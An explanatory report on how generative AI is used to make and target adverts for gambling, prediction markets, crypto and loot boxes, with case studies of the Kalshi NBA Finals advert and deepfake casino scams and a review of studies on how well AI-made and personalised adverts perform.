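# Generative AI and the marketing of gambling, crypto and loot boxes to young and vulnerable people

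## Which products and people are at issue, and how does an advert reach them?

Generative AI is software that produces text, images, sound or video on request. Companies that sell gambling, or products that resemble it, can use generative AI to make adverts, write to customers and answer their questions. People also ask about betting when they use general-purpose chatbots, such as ChatGPT, that no gambling company runs. The products at issue are online casinos and betting, prediction markets, speculative crypto tokens and the loot boxes in video games. The people at issue are mainly the young, and adults whom gambling has hurt or could easily hurt.

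In *The Lancet Public Health Commission on gambling*, Wardle, Degenhardt and colleagues (2024) expect consumers worldwide to lose nearly $700 billion a year to gambling by 2028, and online gambling is the fastest-growing part of the industry.

### The products

Gambling means staking money, or something else of value, on an uncertain event in the hope of winning more. Online casinos offer digital roulette, blackjack and slot machines. An operator is a company that offers gambling, whether or not it holds a licence where the customer lives. In sports betting, the operator sets odds on a match and pays out if the customer is right. A bet on a match used to take ninety minutes to settle, but in-play betting lets customers bet on moments during the match, which brings the pace much closer to that of a slot machine.

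A prediction market is a platform where people buy and sell contracts that pay out if an event happens. If a contract that pays $1 when a certain team wins trades at 40 cents, a buyer can gain 60 cents or lose 40. This is much like a bet, but the winnings come from other customers and the platform makes its money from fees. Kalshi, one of the two best-known American platforms, emphasises this difference. Its spokeswoman told the Associated Press, in WTTW's *Prediction Markets Say They’re Different From Sportsbooks* (2026), that there is "no house that wins when customers lose". But Huamani and Lichtenberg (2026), in *Gen Z’s Joe Camel moment*, cite an analysis of 588 million trades on Polymarket, Kalshi's main rival, in which 69% of users lost money.

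American courts disagree on whether prediction markets are gambling in law. In August 2026, Stempel and Raymond reported for Reuters, a federal appeals court in San Francisco held that the prediction market Kalshi was unlikely to show that federal law stops Nevada from requiring a gaming licence for sports contracts. A court in Philadelphia had ruled in April that New Jersey could not regulate the platform, and ABC News' *Why is New Jersey taking the legal battle over prediction markets* (2026) reports that the state has asked the Supreme Court to settle the matter. The classification matters because most states that allow sports betting set the minimum age at 21, while prediction markets generally admit customers at 18. Prediction markets also operate in Texas and California, where sports betting is illegal.

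Crypto tokens are digital assets that people trade online, and many have little to support their price beyond the hope that someone else will pay more. Wardle and colleagues note that gamblers use crypto as a currency for bets and that crypto markets can themselves work like a betting interface. Trading a token that doubles and collapses within an hour is not far from playing slots, but buying one and holding it for ten years is quite different.

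A loot box is a video game item with random contents, which players buy or earn without knowing what is inside. It may contain in-game currency, a gameplay advantage or a decorative item (a "skin"). The prize usually stays inside the game, but some players bet their skins on outside websites, a practice called skin betting.

These products share an uncertain reward, fast repetition and easy payment. Uncertainty keeps the next attempt interesting, and designers can strengthen this effect. For example, a slot game can show a near miss, or play a winning tune when a customer who staked £1 gets 40p back. Speed shortens the time between a loss and the chance to win it back. Easy payment removes a pause in which a person might stop, and *Online gambling as a public health and regulatory challenge* (2026) adds that cashless payment may make people less aware of what they have lost. Unlike food and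 drink, online gambling doesn't fill the customer up, so only their funds limit how much they can gamble.

These features are stronger in some products than in others. A weekly lottery ticket and a contract on next year's election both have uncertain results, but those results come slowly. The app that sells the election contract may also sell contracts on a tennis match that ends this afternoon.

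### Where the word "addictive" is well founded

Gambling disorder is a diagnosis in both the World Health Organization's International Classification of Diseases (ICD-11) and the American Psychiatric Association's diagnostic manual (DSM-5). Under the ICD-11, a person with the disorder has impaired control over gambling, gives it growing priority over the rest of life, and continues or escalates despite the harm, to the point of substantial distress or impairment. Psychiatrists have used some version of the diagnosis since 1977.

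Addiction is diagnosed in people, so calling a product addictive makes the further claim that its design makes the disorder more likely. There is decent evidence for this claim about fast online gambling. From a worldwide meta-analysis, Wardle and colleagues estimate that gambling disorder could affect 15.8% of adults who use online casino or slot products, against 8.9% of those who bet on sports. Some of that gap may arise because people who already have a problem move to the fastest products, which a comparison of rates cannot rule out. The industry usually attributes harm to the poor choices of a vulnerable minority. Wardle and colleagues reject that explanation, and the way the products work gives them good reason, but product design and individual vulnerability can both contribute.

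Prediction markets are harder to assess because the research does not exist yet. Clinicians told the Associated Press that they see the same behaviour in patients who use them, including lying, secrecy and chasing losses. Marlene Warner, who runs a gambling health charity in Massachusetts, said she could not tell whether the risk was higher, lower or the same. The Gambling Commission's *Gambling Survey for Great Britain* for 2025 gives one indirect hint. It found that problem gambling was at least five times as common among people who bet online on non-sports events, such as elections and TV shows, as among past-year gamblers overall, though this may only be because those people also gamble in many other ways.

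People who buy loot boxes are more likely to have gambling problems. This may be because loot boxes lead players towards gambling, or because people prone to gambling problems buy more of them. The Pan American Health Organization's *Gambling and gaming disorder* treats gaming and gambling as distinct and describes loot boxes as a gambling-like mechanism inside some games. The ICD-11 lists a gaming disorder, but it concerns loss of control over playing, and a child could spend a great deal on loot boxes without having it. Crypto trading has no diagnosis of its own.

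### The people most at risk

Surveys commonly identify people with a gambling problem using the problem gambling score (formally the Problem Gambling Severity Index), which is based on nine questions about the past twelve months. One of them, in the Gambling Commission's questionnaire, is how often "have you gone back to try to win back the money you'd lost?" Each answer scores 0 for "never", 1 for "sometimes", 2 for "most of the time" and 3 for "almost always", so the total ranges from 0 to 27. A total of 1 or 2 counts as low risk, 3 to 7 as moderate risk, and 8 or more as problem gambling.

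Quite different people can get the same score. Someone who answers "sometimes" to eight of the questions scores 8. So does someone who almost always chases losses, almost always bets more than they can afford and feels guilty most of the time, but reports nothing else.

In 2025, 2.4% of adults in Great Britain, roughly 1.3 million people, scored 8 or more. Among those aged 18 to 24 who had gambled in the past year, the share was 10.4%. Surveys that people fill in themselves give higher scores than face-to-face interviews, which the Gambling Commission attributes in good part to under-reporting in front of an interviewer. The score is also not a clinical instrument, as the British charity GambleAware (2023) pointed out when it commissioned a review of it. A score of 8 is not a diagnosis, and a person who scores 5 may be in real trouble. Wardle and colleagues stress that a substantial share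 of all gambling harm falls on people below the diagnostic threshold.

Advertising rules and AI policies might try to protect people with a high score, minors, people who have self-excluded, and people in financial distress.

Measuring problem gambling among minors requires a separate questionnaire. The Gambling Commission's *Young People and Gambling 2025*, a survey of 3,666 pupils aged 11 to 17, counts a child who reports four or more of the listed behaviours as experiencing problem gambling (1.2% of pupils) and one who reports two or three as at risk (2.2%). Not all of this gambling is illegal, since British children may play penny-pusher and claw machines in arcades. People aged 18 to 20 are not minors, but most American states consider them too young to use a sportsbook, although they are old enough to use Kalshi. Timothy Fong, an addiction psychiatrist at UCLA, worries particularly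 about this age group because their brains are still developing.

Self-exclusion is a request by a person to be barred from gambling. In Britain, GamStop passes that request to every licensed online operator, which must honour it; the United States has only a patchwork of state programmes. People who sign up usually know they cannot rely on their own restraint, and a scheme protects them only from the operators it covers. The Associated Press spoke to two men, a soccer coach and a tax accountant, who had excluded themselves from sportsbooks and then relapsed on prediction markets. A later relapse by the accountant began with a free $10 wager on Polymarket. Two cases don't show how often this happens, though the clinicians in the same report recognised the pattern. Kalshi has run its own opt-out programme since March 2025 and is working with Polymarket and others on a shared one. The shared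 programme may or may not connect with the states' lists.

Financial distress has no agreed test, but it covers people who are in debt, have no savings or cannot meet ordinary bills. The same £50 loss does them more damage, and the promise of quick money is more tempting to them. The coach told the Associated Press that a $2,000 pay cheque would arrive on a Friday and be gone by the weekend. In England, 4.5% of adults in the most deprived areas score 8 or more, compared with 1.2% in the least deprived.

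The groups overlap heavily and are commercially important. According to the World Health Organization's *Gambling* (2024), people who gamble at harmful levels generate about 60% of the industry's revenue. An operator that looks for more customers like those who bring in the most revenue will therefore target people who gamble harmfully, even without meaning to.

### From the brief to the viewer

A hypothetical gambling operator wants new customers before a big football weekend. Its marketing staff write a brief to promote in-play betting to men who follow football, offer them a free bet, and pay no more than a set amount per new account. The operator may hire an agency for a fee or use an affiliate, a third party that it pays only for the customers it sends. Affiliates often work at some distance from the operator's compliance staff.

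The next step is the creative work: a script, a presenter, footage and a headline. Generative AI is first used at this stage, because it can make the video itself, including a synthetic presenter who may or may not resemble a real person. It can also write fifty versions of the headline for different audiences, such as students, night-shift workers or fans of a particular club. Campaigns used to have few variants because staff had to write each one.

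The agency or affiliate then submits the advert to a platform such as Instagram or YouTube, which checks it against its own rules, largely by automated means. After review, the platform's software chooses which users see the advert, a step called ad delivery. The software aims to maximise a predicted response, such as the click-through rate (the share of showings that lead to a click). The prediction relies on profiling, the automated use of personal data to guess a person's interests or behaviour. This technology is older than, and different from, the one that makes the video. Operators and affiliates supply some of the data. Wardle and colleagues describe a 2022 investigation which found that one British online operator had shared customer data with 44 outside organisations.

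A viewer who clicks arrives at a landing page with the offer, its conditions and a form to open an account. Once the viewer has an account, the operator can contact them directly by email, text or notification. It can send bonuses to inactive customers, and some sites prompt customers to deposit more as they log out. Follow-up messaging is the third place where generative AI can be used, since a language model can tailor each message to the recipient's betting history.

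The fourth is the chatbot that answers the customer. It may be the operator's own assistant on its website, or a general-purpose chatbot that someone asks for a good betting site. In the second case almost all of the chain is missing: there is no brief, no platform review and perhaps no advertiser.

### Four kinds of promotion

Rules and evidence differ by how a promotion reaches people, and the different kinds of promotion are easy to confuse on a phone screen. A paid advert is one that an advertiser pays a platform to show. It goes through platform review and ad delivery, and it leaves a record of who paid. Huamani and Lichtenberg describe a paid Polymarket advert on Meta's platforms in which an influencer hangs from a hot air balloon and lets go.

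A paid advert can feature a star, but an influencer post appears on the influencer's own account, to followers who came for something else, and the operator pays the influencer. Wardle and colleagues describe a footballer, partnered with a Brazilian online casino, who live-streamed a betting session on a service that had, in theory, banned casino streams. Followers may not know about the payment unless the influencer discloses it. Since 2023, French law has allowed influencers to promote gambling only on platforms that can hide the post from under-18s, and only with that block switched on.

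Operators can post on their own social media accounts for free, and the posts spread if people share them. When Rory McIlroy won the Masters golf tournament in 2026, Kalshi posted his photograph on Instagram with the caption "Wait he's goated" (the greatest of all time). The post included no bet or odds. In nine months of 2018, 417 Twitter accounts of gambling companies and their partners sent 536,339 tweets that advertised bets, plus about 350,000 that only promoted the brand.

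When a chatbot recommends a gambling operator, it is answering a question, so the user has already shown an interest in gambling. The company that runs the chatbot may have no dealings with that operator. Most research on gambling promotion concerns adverts and sponsorship, and its results do not necessarily apply to a private reply that one person reads once. These replies leave no public record, and two people who ask the same question may get different ones, so a regulator who wants to know what a chatbot recommends has to ask it many times.

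## What has generative video changed about these adverts?

In June 2025 the prediction market Kalshi ran a 30-second advert during the NBA Finals, the American basketball championship, using footage made entirely with generative AI. The advert is unusually well documented because its maker published his method and Kalshi disclosed part of the cost.

### How one person made the Kalshi advert

Kalshi gave the director, P.J. Accetturo, a list of themes and bits of dialogue, according to NPR's *An AI video ad is making a splash*. He thought up ten strange characters to speak the lines, asked the chatbots Gemini and ChatGPT for ideas, and shaped the best ones into a simple script. Gemini then turned the script into a shot list, with a detailed prompt for each shot, and Accetturo fed the prompts into Veo 3, Google's video generator. He asked for only five prompts at a time because the quality dropped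 when he asked for more. When a clip came out wrong, he asked Gemini to change the prompt.

Veo 3 produced 300 to 400 clips, and Accetturo could use 15 of them. He edited those with ordinary software and added music. He worked alone and says the work took two days, though The Keyword's *Kalshi airs AI-generated ad during NBA Finals using Google's Veo 3* gives two to three.

People still made the important choices. Kalshi picked the themes, and Accetturo chose the jokes and threw away at least 95% of the clips. Accetturo, who had been directing for more than 15 years, warned in PetaPixel's *The ‘Most Unhinged’ AI-Generated Gambling Ad Ran During the NBA Finals* (2025), "Just because this was cheap doesn't mean anyone can do it."

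### What it cost, and what it would cost now

Kalshi's spokesman, Jack Such, told NPR that prompting the AI cost "under $2,000". That is at most $133 for each of the 15 usable clips, which took 20 to 27 attempts each. The finished advert cost at most $1,000 for every 15 seconds, a common length for a social media advert.

Video generation has become much cheaper since then. Google's price list for developers puts its newer model, Gemini Omni Flash, at about $0.10 per second of 720p video. The latest version costs the same, according to *Gemini Omni 1.1 Flash pricing* (Adi, 2026). The table repeats the Kalshi calculation at that price. It assumes that every clip lasted eight seconds, the usual length for Veo 3, and that the director would discard as many clips as before, so 300 to 400 clips come to 2,400 to 3,200 seconds of video.

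| | Kalshi's figure, June 2025 | Same work at $0.10 a second, late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Whole 30-second advert | up to $2,000 | $240 to $320 |
| Each usable clip | up to $133 | $16 to $21 |
| Each 15 seconds of finished advert | up to $1,000 | $120 to $160 |

The 2026 figures could be too high, because a newer model probably produces fewer unusable clips. If one in ten were usable, the whole advert would cost $120. The figures could also be too low if the advert is made at a higher resolution. Adi puts 4K video at about nine times the price per second of a rough 360p draft.

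None of these figures includes Accetturo's fee, which Kalshi would not disclose. He says most of his productions cost between $10,000 and $40,000. If the Kalshi advert fell in that range and the price included generating the video, AI accounted for between 5% and 20% of it. The rest would have paid for a person's time and judgement, so a further fall in the price of generating video would barely change what clients pay for such adverts.

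Accetturo also claimed a 95% saving compared with traditional advertising, which Gizmodo reports as his own estimate, but he gave no budget to support it. He told NPR that the adverts alongside his probably cost hundreds of thousands of dollars. A 95% saving would cut a $200,000 advert to $10,000 and an $800,000 advert to $40,000, which roughly fits his usual prices. It doesn't fit the $2,000, which would be a saving of 99% or more. The claim is plausible, but he has a commercial interest in it because he sells the cheaper method.

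### Where the saving matters

On television, production is a small part of the cost of an advert. Airtime for a 30-second slot in the Super Bowl, the American football final, costs $7 million to $8 million, according to DesignRush's *Kalshi’s $2K NBA Finals AI Ad Shows Why Big-Budget Commercials Are Dying*. If an advertiser pays $7 million for the slot and $300,000 for the film, cutting the cost of the film by 95% saves $285,000, less than 4% of the total. Kalshi's slot was cheaper, since the advert ran in YouTube TV's stream of Game 3, according to NPR, but the $2,000 doesn't include airtime.

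Companies that can afford television still pay people to appear in their adverts. In September 2026 the sports trading platform Novig released an advert with the actress Sydney Sweeney, a day after Polymarket released one with the basketball player LeBron James. Kalshi has used Lionel Messi and Timothée Chalamet (Grigera Naón, 2026, *Prediction markets spend big on celebrity campaigns*). Kalshi's chief marketing officer, Allan Maman, described his team's work as "80% intuition, 20% maybe AI" to Lichtenberg (2026, *Kalshi’s ‘chronically online’ war room figured out World Cup virality*).

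Maman's team also thinks that live events gain value as synthetic content fills the internet. It sends a mobile robot called BingBot to mingle with sports fans, and says it drew about half a billion unpaid views around one NBA Finals. Accetturo claims more than 30 million views in three weeks for the AI advert. Both figures come from people with a commercial interest, and nobody has checked that they measure the same thing, but the large gap suggests that Kalshi's most popular content was not its cheapest to make.

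Production used to be the main expense for an unpaid post, or one with a $200 advertising budget, because the airtime costs little or nothing. If an affiliate wants a synthetic presenter to talk to the camera for 15 seconds, each attempt costs $1.50 at $0.10 a second. If one attempt in ten is good enough, a finished clip costs $15, and fifty versions, each for a different town or football club, cost $750. Hiring an actor and a camera operator for fifty versions would cost far more.

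Because each version is cheap to make, advertisers also lose less money when one fails. Debra Aho Williamson, a marketing analyst, told NPR that advertisers can now show a few concepts to a small group and drop the ones that don't work. Alok Saboo, a marketing professor at Georgia State University, expects different viewers to see different versions of the same advert. Generative video also makes the ad delivery software described in the previous section more useful, because a platform that predicts clicks can do more with fifty adverts than with one.

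The volume of adverts can probably grow most on social media, particularly in unpaid posts, which don't go through a platform's advert review. This is an inference from prices, and nobody has measured it. People have limited time to look at their phones, so fifty times as many adverts would not mean fifty times as much viewing.

### What the adverts contain

The Kalshi advert is a string of absurd scenes. A pot-bellied man cradles a Chihuahua, a bride flees the police on a golf cart, a farmer lies in a pool full of eggs and an alien drinks beer. The characters shout their picks for the basketball title and mention other things Kalshi's customers can put money on, such as the price of eggs and the number of hurricanes in a year.

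The tool's limits partly explain this style. With fifteen clips in 30 seconds, the advert changes scene every two seconds on average. Gizmodo notes that Veo 3 had trouble keeping people and places consistent between scenes, and an advert that never returns to a scene avoids the problem. Accetturo told Kalshi that the best use of Veo 3 was "crazy people doing crazy things". Williamson thought the result suited its subject, though she needed several viewings to work out what the advert was for.

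Other adverts use a synthetic presenter who speaks to the viewer as an ordinary person would. *ASA upholds complaint against Midnite over AI-generated character in TikTok ad* (Evans, 2026) reports that the British betting company Midnite did this in a paid TikTok advert, with an invented character who looked under 25. Blockport's *AI personas, fan accounts fuel unregulated UK gambling* describes research that found AI-generated YouTube personas promoting unlicensed gambling. These personas also helped customers get past checks by offering account verification and ways to get round location blocks with a VPN, which hides where a user is.

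A synthetic presenter replaces only part of what a human influencer provides. AdNews' *Australian influencers found advertising illegal offshore gambling sites* (2026) reports that Rainbet, a crypto casino registered in Curaçao, recruits influencers with mostly young male followers and allegedly pays upwards of $50,000. That money buys a presenter and, more importantly, an audience that already trusts them, which an invented character doesn't have at the start.

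### Famous faces without consent

The quickest way to give an advert a face that viewers trust is to copy someone famous. Makers of fake casino adverts often do this, and even licensed companies have used people's likenesses without asking. For example, *AFL Tells Sportsbet to Remove AI Videos of Players* (Tupikova, 2026) reported that the Australian bookmaker Sportsbet deleted AI-generated clips of two Australian rules footballers after their union complained.

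The fullest account of a fake endorsement comes from the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's decisions about what stays on its platforms. In September 2024, a Facebook user posted a video in which the retired Brazilian footballer Ronaldo Nazário appears to recommend an app for Plinko, a game where a ball drops through pegs to land on a prize. The video also shows a schoolteacher, a bus driver and a grocery worker with their average salaries, and the imitated voice says players can earn more than these workers. The link led to a different game, Bubble Shooter. Meta left the post up even though it had more than 600,000 views and over 50 users had reported it. The Board's *AI-Manipulated Video Promoting Gambling* records that Meta removed the post only after the Board took up the case, and then agreed that it broke the rule against posing as a famous person to defraud people.

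The post had also run as a paid advert. Meta disabled the advert for breaking its advertising rules but left the identical unpaid post online, because disabling an advert did not trigger a check of the post behind it. Only Meta's specialist teams could remove posts with fake celebrities, which Meta defended by saying that ordinary reviewers can't easily tell whether a star really endorsed a product. The Board replied that some fakes are obvious, and pointed out that Ronaldo's lips did not match the words. That was a fair answer about a video posted in 2024, but it is weaker for newer fakes because current video generators produce speech and picture together.

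Other fakes have appeared on several platforms and in several countries:

- In October 2024 the security company CloudSEK identified deepfakes of the cricketer Virat Kohli and the businessman Mukesh Ambani. They promoted fraudulent gaming apps through a counterfeit version of Google's Play Store, according to OECD's *Deepfake Videos Used in Global Phishing Scam* (2024).
- In September 2026 an Instagram advert for an offshore casino aimed at people in Alberta used a deepfake of the father of Alphonso Davies, the Canadian footballer. The police arrest him over a vault of cash, he is cleared, and he then urges viewers to play at the same casino. Tupikova (2026), in *Offshore Casino Uses a Deepfake of Alphonso Davies's Father*, and Keast (2026), in *Fake Davies Ad Highlights Alberta’s Illegal iGaming Problem*, both reported the advert as a fake.
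- From November 2025 to November 2026, sponsored social media adverts used AI-generated images of the YouTuber MrBeast, the boxer Jake Paul and the musician Post Malone to claim that they had launched casinos. The security company CTM360 found the campaign and confirmed that none of the three had any link to the casinos.
- The British consumer organisation behind Which?'s *Deepfake warning* exposed a video that imitated a BBC news report to promote a casino-style app called Jellys Rush. The video promised every new player at least £10,000 within three days.

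In the CTM360 case, a person who taps the advert sees what looks like a page in Google's or Apple's app store, offering a $450 bonus. The install button adds a web page to the phone's home screen, where it looks like an app and can keep sending alerts about bonuses and jackpots. CyberSec24's *Fake App Store Pages Push Celebrity Casino Scams* (2026) reports that these pages lead to unlicensed offshore casinos. Customers who try to withdraw money have to deposit more first, according to Xcelcor's *MrBeast casino app ad?* (2026).

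This is closer to theft than to gambling, and the losses it causes belong partly in fraud statistics. But the alerts reach people the same way an operator's own messages do, and an unlicensed casino has no duty to check GamStop or any other self-exclusion list. The fakes also promise an income, which the Kalshi advert does not. The teacher's salary in the Ronaldo video and the single mother who becomes a millionaire in the Jellys Rush video are meant to attract people who are short of money.

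Generative AI has changed the cost of these adverts more than anything else about them. Polymarket has to pay LeBron James, but a fraudster can copy a star for only the cost of generating the copy. Google's list price for a still image is about 7 cents.

### Memes for young adults

Prediction markets can do much of their meme marketing without a video generator. Polymarket posted a real video of the basketball player Damian Lillard recovering from an injury with the words "The league is cooked", meaning that his rivals should worry. Fliff, a free-to-play "social sportsbook" where customers can also pay, used a common meme of a car swerving towards a motorway exit. A Kalshi advert showed chimpanzees in suits at a party.

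Jason Levin, whose company sells meme templates that he says both Kalshi and Polymarket have used, told Huamani and Lichtenberg, "If you want to attract a younger audience, you're going to use memes." He has an interest in making memes sound effective, but he was describing their aim, and he knows the customers. Stephen Findeisen, a YouTuber who investigates scams, said a platform would want people so young because the first company to win a customer may keep them for years, and "the hardest wager to get is the first wager".

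Polymarket declined to comment. Fliff said that it offers a "fun, social and rewarding experience" and takes measures to make sure people play responsibly. It put the average age of customers who make a purchase at 26. Kalshi's Such said that memes are "just a part of corporate branding nowadays" and don't necessarily relate to the viewers' age. He put the average age of a Kalshi user at 33. He also said that the company asks some new users for a live selfie to keep children out, and that it had rejected a proposal to shower the screen with confetti after a trade.

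An average age of 33 is weak evidence of how many customers are very young, because the average would be the same if half were 21 and half were 45. It also covers only people who have opened accounts. Many more people see the memes, and the selfie check, which can stop a 15-year-old from trading, doesn't limit who sees them.

Kalshi may well be telling the truth about its intentions. Huamani and Lichtenberg compare the memes to Joe Camel, the cartoon mascot launched by the tobacco company R.J. Reynolds in 1988. The company maintained that it was advertising to adults, but research published in 1991 concluded that the campaign worked far better on children than on adults. An advertiser's actual audience can differ from its stated target, and only data on who saw the adverts can establish who that audience was.

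### How many gambling adverts are made with AI?

Nobody has published a reliable figure for the share of gambling adverts that use AI, or for how fast that share is growing. CTM360 counted more than 36,000 web pages in one scam campaign, but many of those pages may share the same few adverts.

One obstacle to counting AI-generated adverts is detecting them. VERA Files, a Philippine fact-checking organisation, examined a fake television news report that promoted an online gambling site. The video contained an obvious mistake, as the supposed reporter gave a male colleague's name. Yet when specialists ran it through several detection tools, one flagged all of the audio as AI-generated, another found a 66% match with a live human voice, and a third rated the use of AI "very unlikely". If the tools give conflicting results for a clumsy fake, a count that relies on them will be unreliable.

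Labels don't solve the problem either. Meta attaches its "AI info" label when a file carries a watermark or other hidden marker, or when the person who posts it discloses that they used AI. The Ronaldo video had no marker or disclosure, so it had no label. Meta told the Oversight Board that it has labelled a large volume of content this way, but it publishes no figures on how well the method works.

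Any count of AI-made adverts would also need to define "AI-made". The Kalshi advert combines AI footage with a client's dialogue and a human edit, and most people would call it AI-made. An advert with real actors and a ChatGPT script is harder to classify, and viewers could not tell that AI was involved.

The known cases are also a skewed sample. They come from complaints, fact-checkers and security companies that look for fraud, so many of them involve famous faces and broken promises. People have little reason to report a competent advert in which an invented presenter promotes a licensed operator.

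## Do AI-written and personalised adverts sell better?

An advert that is cheaper to make can still be a poor investment if fewer people respond to it. Researchers have compared AI-made adverts with human-made ones in surveys, where people say which they prefer, and in live campaigns, where people scrolling through a feed either click or don't. These experiments advertised things like an invented phone, cleaning products, outdoor trips, a travel article and a think tank's annual report, and none of them set out to test gambling adverts.

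### What people say they prefer

*LLM-Generated Ads* (Meguellati, Civelli and colleagues, 2025) reports two online experiments with adverts for the invented phone. One, with 400 people in the United States, tested adverts that fit the viewer's personality. The adverts were aimed at people high in either openness (roughly, a taste for new ideas) or neuroticism (a tendency to worry). GPT-3.5, an early language model, wrote a one-line advert for each trait, and the researchers took the human-written lines from older research. Each participant rated one of the four lines, picked a favourite from all four and then filled in a personality questionnaire.

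The AI lines got 51.1% of the choices and the human lines 48.9%, a gap small enough to be due to chance. The most popular line was the human one for openness, with 31.8% against 26.2% for its AI counterpart. The AI line for neuroticism did better than the human one, with 24.9% against 17.0%.

The evidence that matching the advert to the viewer helped is weaker than it looks. People high in openness rated the AI's openness advert 4.14 out of 5, compared with 3.71 among everyone else, but this may be because people who like new things also like new phones. Neurotic people rated the neuroticism adverts slightly lower than other people did, whoever had written them, although those differences could be due to chance.

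In the other experiment, 800 people chose between two adverts with a picture and text, one made by a person and one by AI. Each pair used one persuasion principle: authority (experts recommend it), consensus (everyone has one), cognition (a rational case for its features) or scarcity (buy before it's gone). The AI text came from GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Llama 4, and the pictures from the image generator Midjourney. One of the researchers, who had no advertising training, picked the version to use.

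The AI adverts won by 59.1% to 40.9%. Their share was 63.0% for authority, 62.5% for consensus and 59.5% for cognition, but only 51.5% for scarcity, effectively a tie. Meguellati and colleagues suggest that people recognise urgency as a sales trick and resist it however well the advert is made. If so, AI would add least to offers such as a free bet that expires at kick-off.

After choosing an advert, participants guessed which one was AI-made, and 58.4% guessed correctly. These 467 people had split almost evenly, with 235 choosing the AI advert and 232 the human one. Those who guessed wrongly had preferred the AI advert by 238 to 95, which accounts for almost all of its overall lead. The AI advert's share was 50.3% in the first group and 71.5% in the second, a 21.2-point gap that Meguellati and colleagues call a detection penalty. They conclude that the AI adverts won in spite of it, because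 50.3% is more than the 40.9% that the human adverts scored overall. But the 50.3% should be compared with the 49.7% that the human adverts scored among the same people.

The size of the penalty is also uncertain. People guessed after they had chosen, so some may have assumed the advert they liked less was the AI one.

Each of the 800 participants saw one of only four pairs of adverts, so a better human designer might have reversed the result. Nobody in the study actually bought a phone, either. A larger test found the opposite. *AI Ads Are Good Enough* (2026), by the market research company Ipsos, tested 20 video adverts, half of them AI-made, on 3,000 American consumers. Most of them couldn't tell which were AI-made, but the human-made adverts did better on emotional engagement. Syracuse University's *Newhouse Research Finds AI Ads Fall Short on Sales Impact* (2026), which describes the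 same study, reports that they also did better on predicted short-term sales. That forecast is based on survey answers, so this is also evidence about what people say rather than what they buy.

### What people click on

Ju and Aral (2026) report the largest experiment on AI help with advert-making that also ran the adverts in public, in *Collaborating with AI Agents*. In October 2024 they gave 2,234 people 40 minutes to make adverts for a think tank's year-end report. Some worked with another person and others with an AI agent built on GPT-4o, which could chat, write copy and choose or generate pictures. People who worked with the AI produced 50% more adverts each. Independent raters thought the AI-assisted adverts had better text but worse pictures.

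Ju and Aral then ran about 2,000 of the adverts on the social network X for 20 days in early 2025. They used 400 campaigns of five adverts and gave each campaign its own set of American postcodes so that the campaigns would not overlap. X showed the adverts 4,932,373 times and recorded 7,546 clicks, a click-through rate of about 0.15%, or one click for every 654 showings.

The two kinds of team did about equally well. The estimated click-through rate was 1% lower for the AI-assisted adverts, with a margin of error from about 6% lower to 4% higher, so a large advantage for either side is unlikely. The better text probably helped a little. Each extra point for text on the raters' seven-point scale was associated with about 3.5% more clicks, but the AI had raised the average by only a third of a point. That works out at a gain of about 1%, too small for the experiment to detect.

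The study compared a human partner with an AI partner. It did not compare human adverts with AI adverts, because the all-human teams could also generate pictures with DALL-E 3, OpenAI's image generator at the time. Both models are now old.

The widest evidence on adverts with fully AI-generated pictures comes from Taboola, a company that places adverts on news sites and gave advertisers a free image generator in the summer of 2023. *AI in disguise* (Exner, Hartmann and colleagues, 2025) compared these adverts with ones that used human-made pictures. Advertisers chose where to use the tool, and they may have used it in campaigns that were going to do well anyway. The researchers therefore looked only at 4,633 "sibling" adverts, which the same advertiser had launched on the same day in the same campaign, some with AI pictures and some without. Overall, the siblings with AI pictures had a click-through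 rate of 0.76%, against 0.65% for those with human-made ones. But those totals mix campaigns, and some campaigns get more clicks than others whatever the picture. When the researchers compared adverts only with their own siblings, they found no significant difference, meaning that chance could explain any gap.

That average depends on how many of the AI pictures looked AI-made. Exner and colleagues had five people judge this for each picture. In their model, AI pictures that looked definitely human-made got about a third more clicks than human pictures with the same rating, while AI pictures that looked definitely AI-made got about a fifth fewer. The raters judged about 41% of the AI pictures to be likely or definitely AI-made. Image generators have improved a lot since 2023, so that share has probably fallen, and the average may now favour AI.

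More recent tests favour AI-made adverts. NYU Stern, New York University's business school, reports that in research by Anindya Ghose, Hyesoo Lee and co-authors, fully AI-made adverts raised click-through rates by up to 19%, while human adverts edited by AI showed no gain. Clicks fell by 31.5% when viewers were told that AI had made the advert. This fits the Taboola result and gives advertisers a commercial reason not to mention the AI.

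The biggest gain comes from a live Instagram campaign for a company that sells outdoor activities. Remi Daviet and Yohei Nishimura combined an image generator with software that predicted which pictures would get clicks and suit the brand, and they updated the predictions with live results. INFORMS's *AI-Generated Ads Dramatically Outperform Human Designers in Live Campaign* (2026) reports a click-through rate of 0.98% for their pictures, 51% higher than the 0.65% for a professional designer's. Pictures from another AI system, which aimed only to make them attractive, got 0.78%. The lead was smaller in a test 18 months later, when the system, without retraining, got 3.38% against 3.24% for the company's own current campaign, a lead of 4%. The first test also used only one designer, who may have been easy to beat.

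The few studies that measured purchases, not just clicks, found small effects. Exner and colleagues found no significant difference in the share of clicks that led to a purchase for Taboola adverts that aimed at purchases. *Generative AI and Sales Productivity* (2025) reports field experiments in which AI-written marketing content made an online retailer's customers 3% more likely to buy something. The amount they spent rose by 1.6%, which could be due to chance.

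### Does personalisation add much?

Adverts can be personalised by guessing what kind of person the viewer is, or by using what a particular customer has done. The evidence that guessing works is poor. The evidence for using a customer's own history is better, though it rests mainly on one experiment.

In *How Persuasive Are LLMs in the Wild?*, El Fraihi, Amieur and colleagues used language models to write adverts for a travel article and ran them live on Meta's platforms in Britain. The adverts were aimed at women, men, people aged 18 to 24 and people aged 55 and over. For each group they ran an image with no text, a general advert and three tailored ones. One tailored advert copied the group's supposed way of talking, another added themes that supposedly interest it, and the third picked out the parts of the article most likely to appeal to it. About 500 to 800 people saw each version.

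Tailoring did not significantly raise engagement (likes, shares, comments and saves) over the general advert. Among people aged 55 and over, 14% of those who saw the advert written in their supposed way of talking engaged with it, against 19% for the general one. Among 18-to-24-year-olds, the same approach got 26% against 20%. On its own, the gap among young adults would look real, but the experiment included twelve tailored adverts, and one gap of that size could easily appear by chance. It would be worth repeating the test with a larger group of young adults. Meta's software also chose which users saw each version, so the differences may partly reflect who saw the adverts.

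The same researchers showed the adverts to 800 people in a survey. Men, women and young adults most often preferred the general advert, yet it did no better than the others in the live test. Older adults thought that people like them would prefer the advert written in their own way of talking, but that advert lowered engagement. These mismatches are a good reason to be cautious about the phone survey, which asked the same kind of question.

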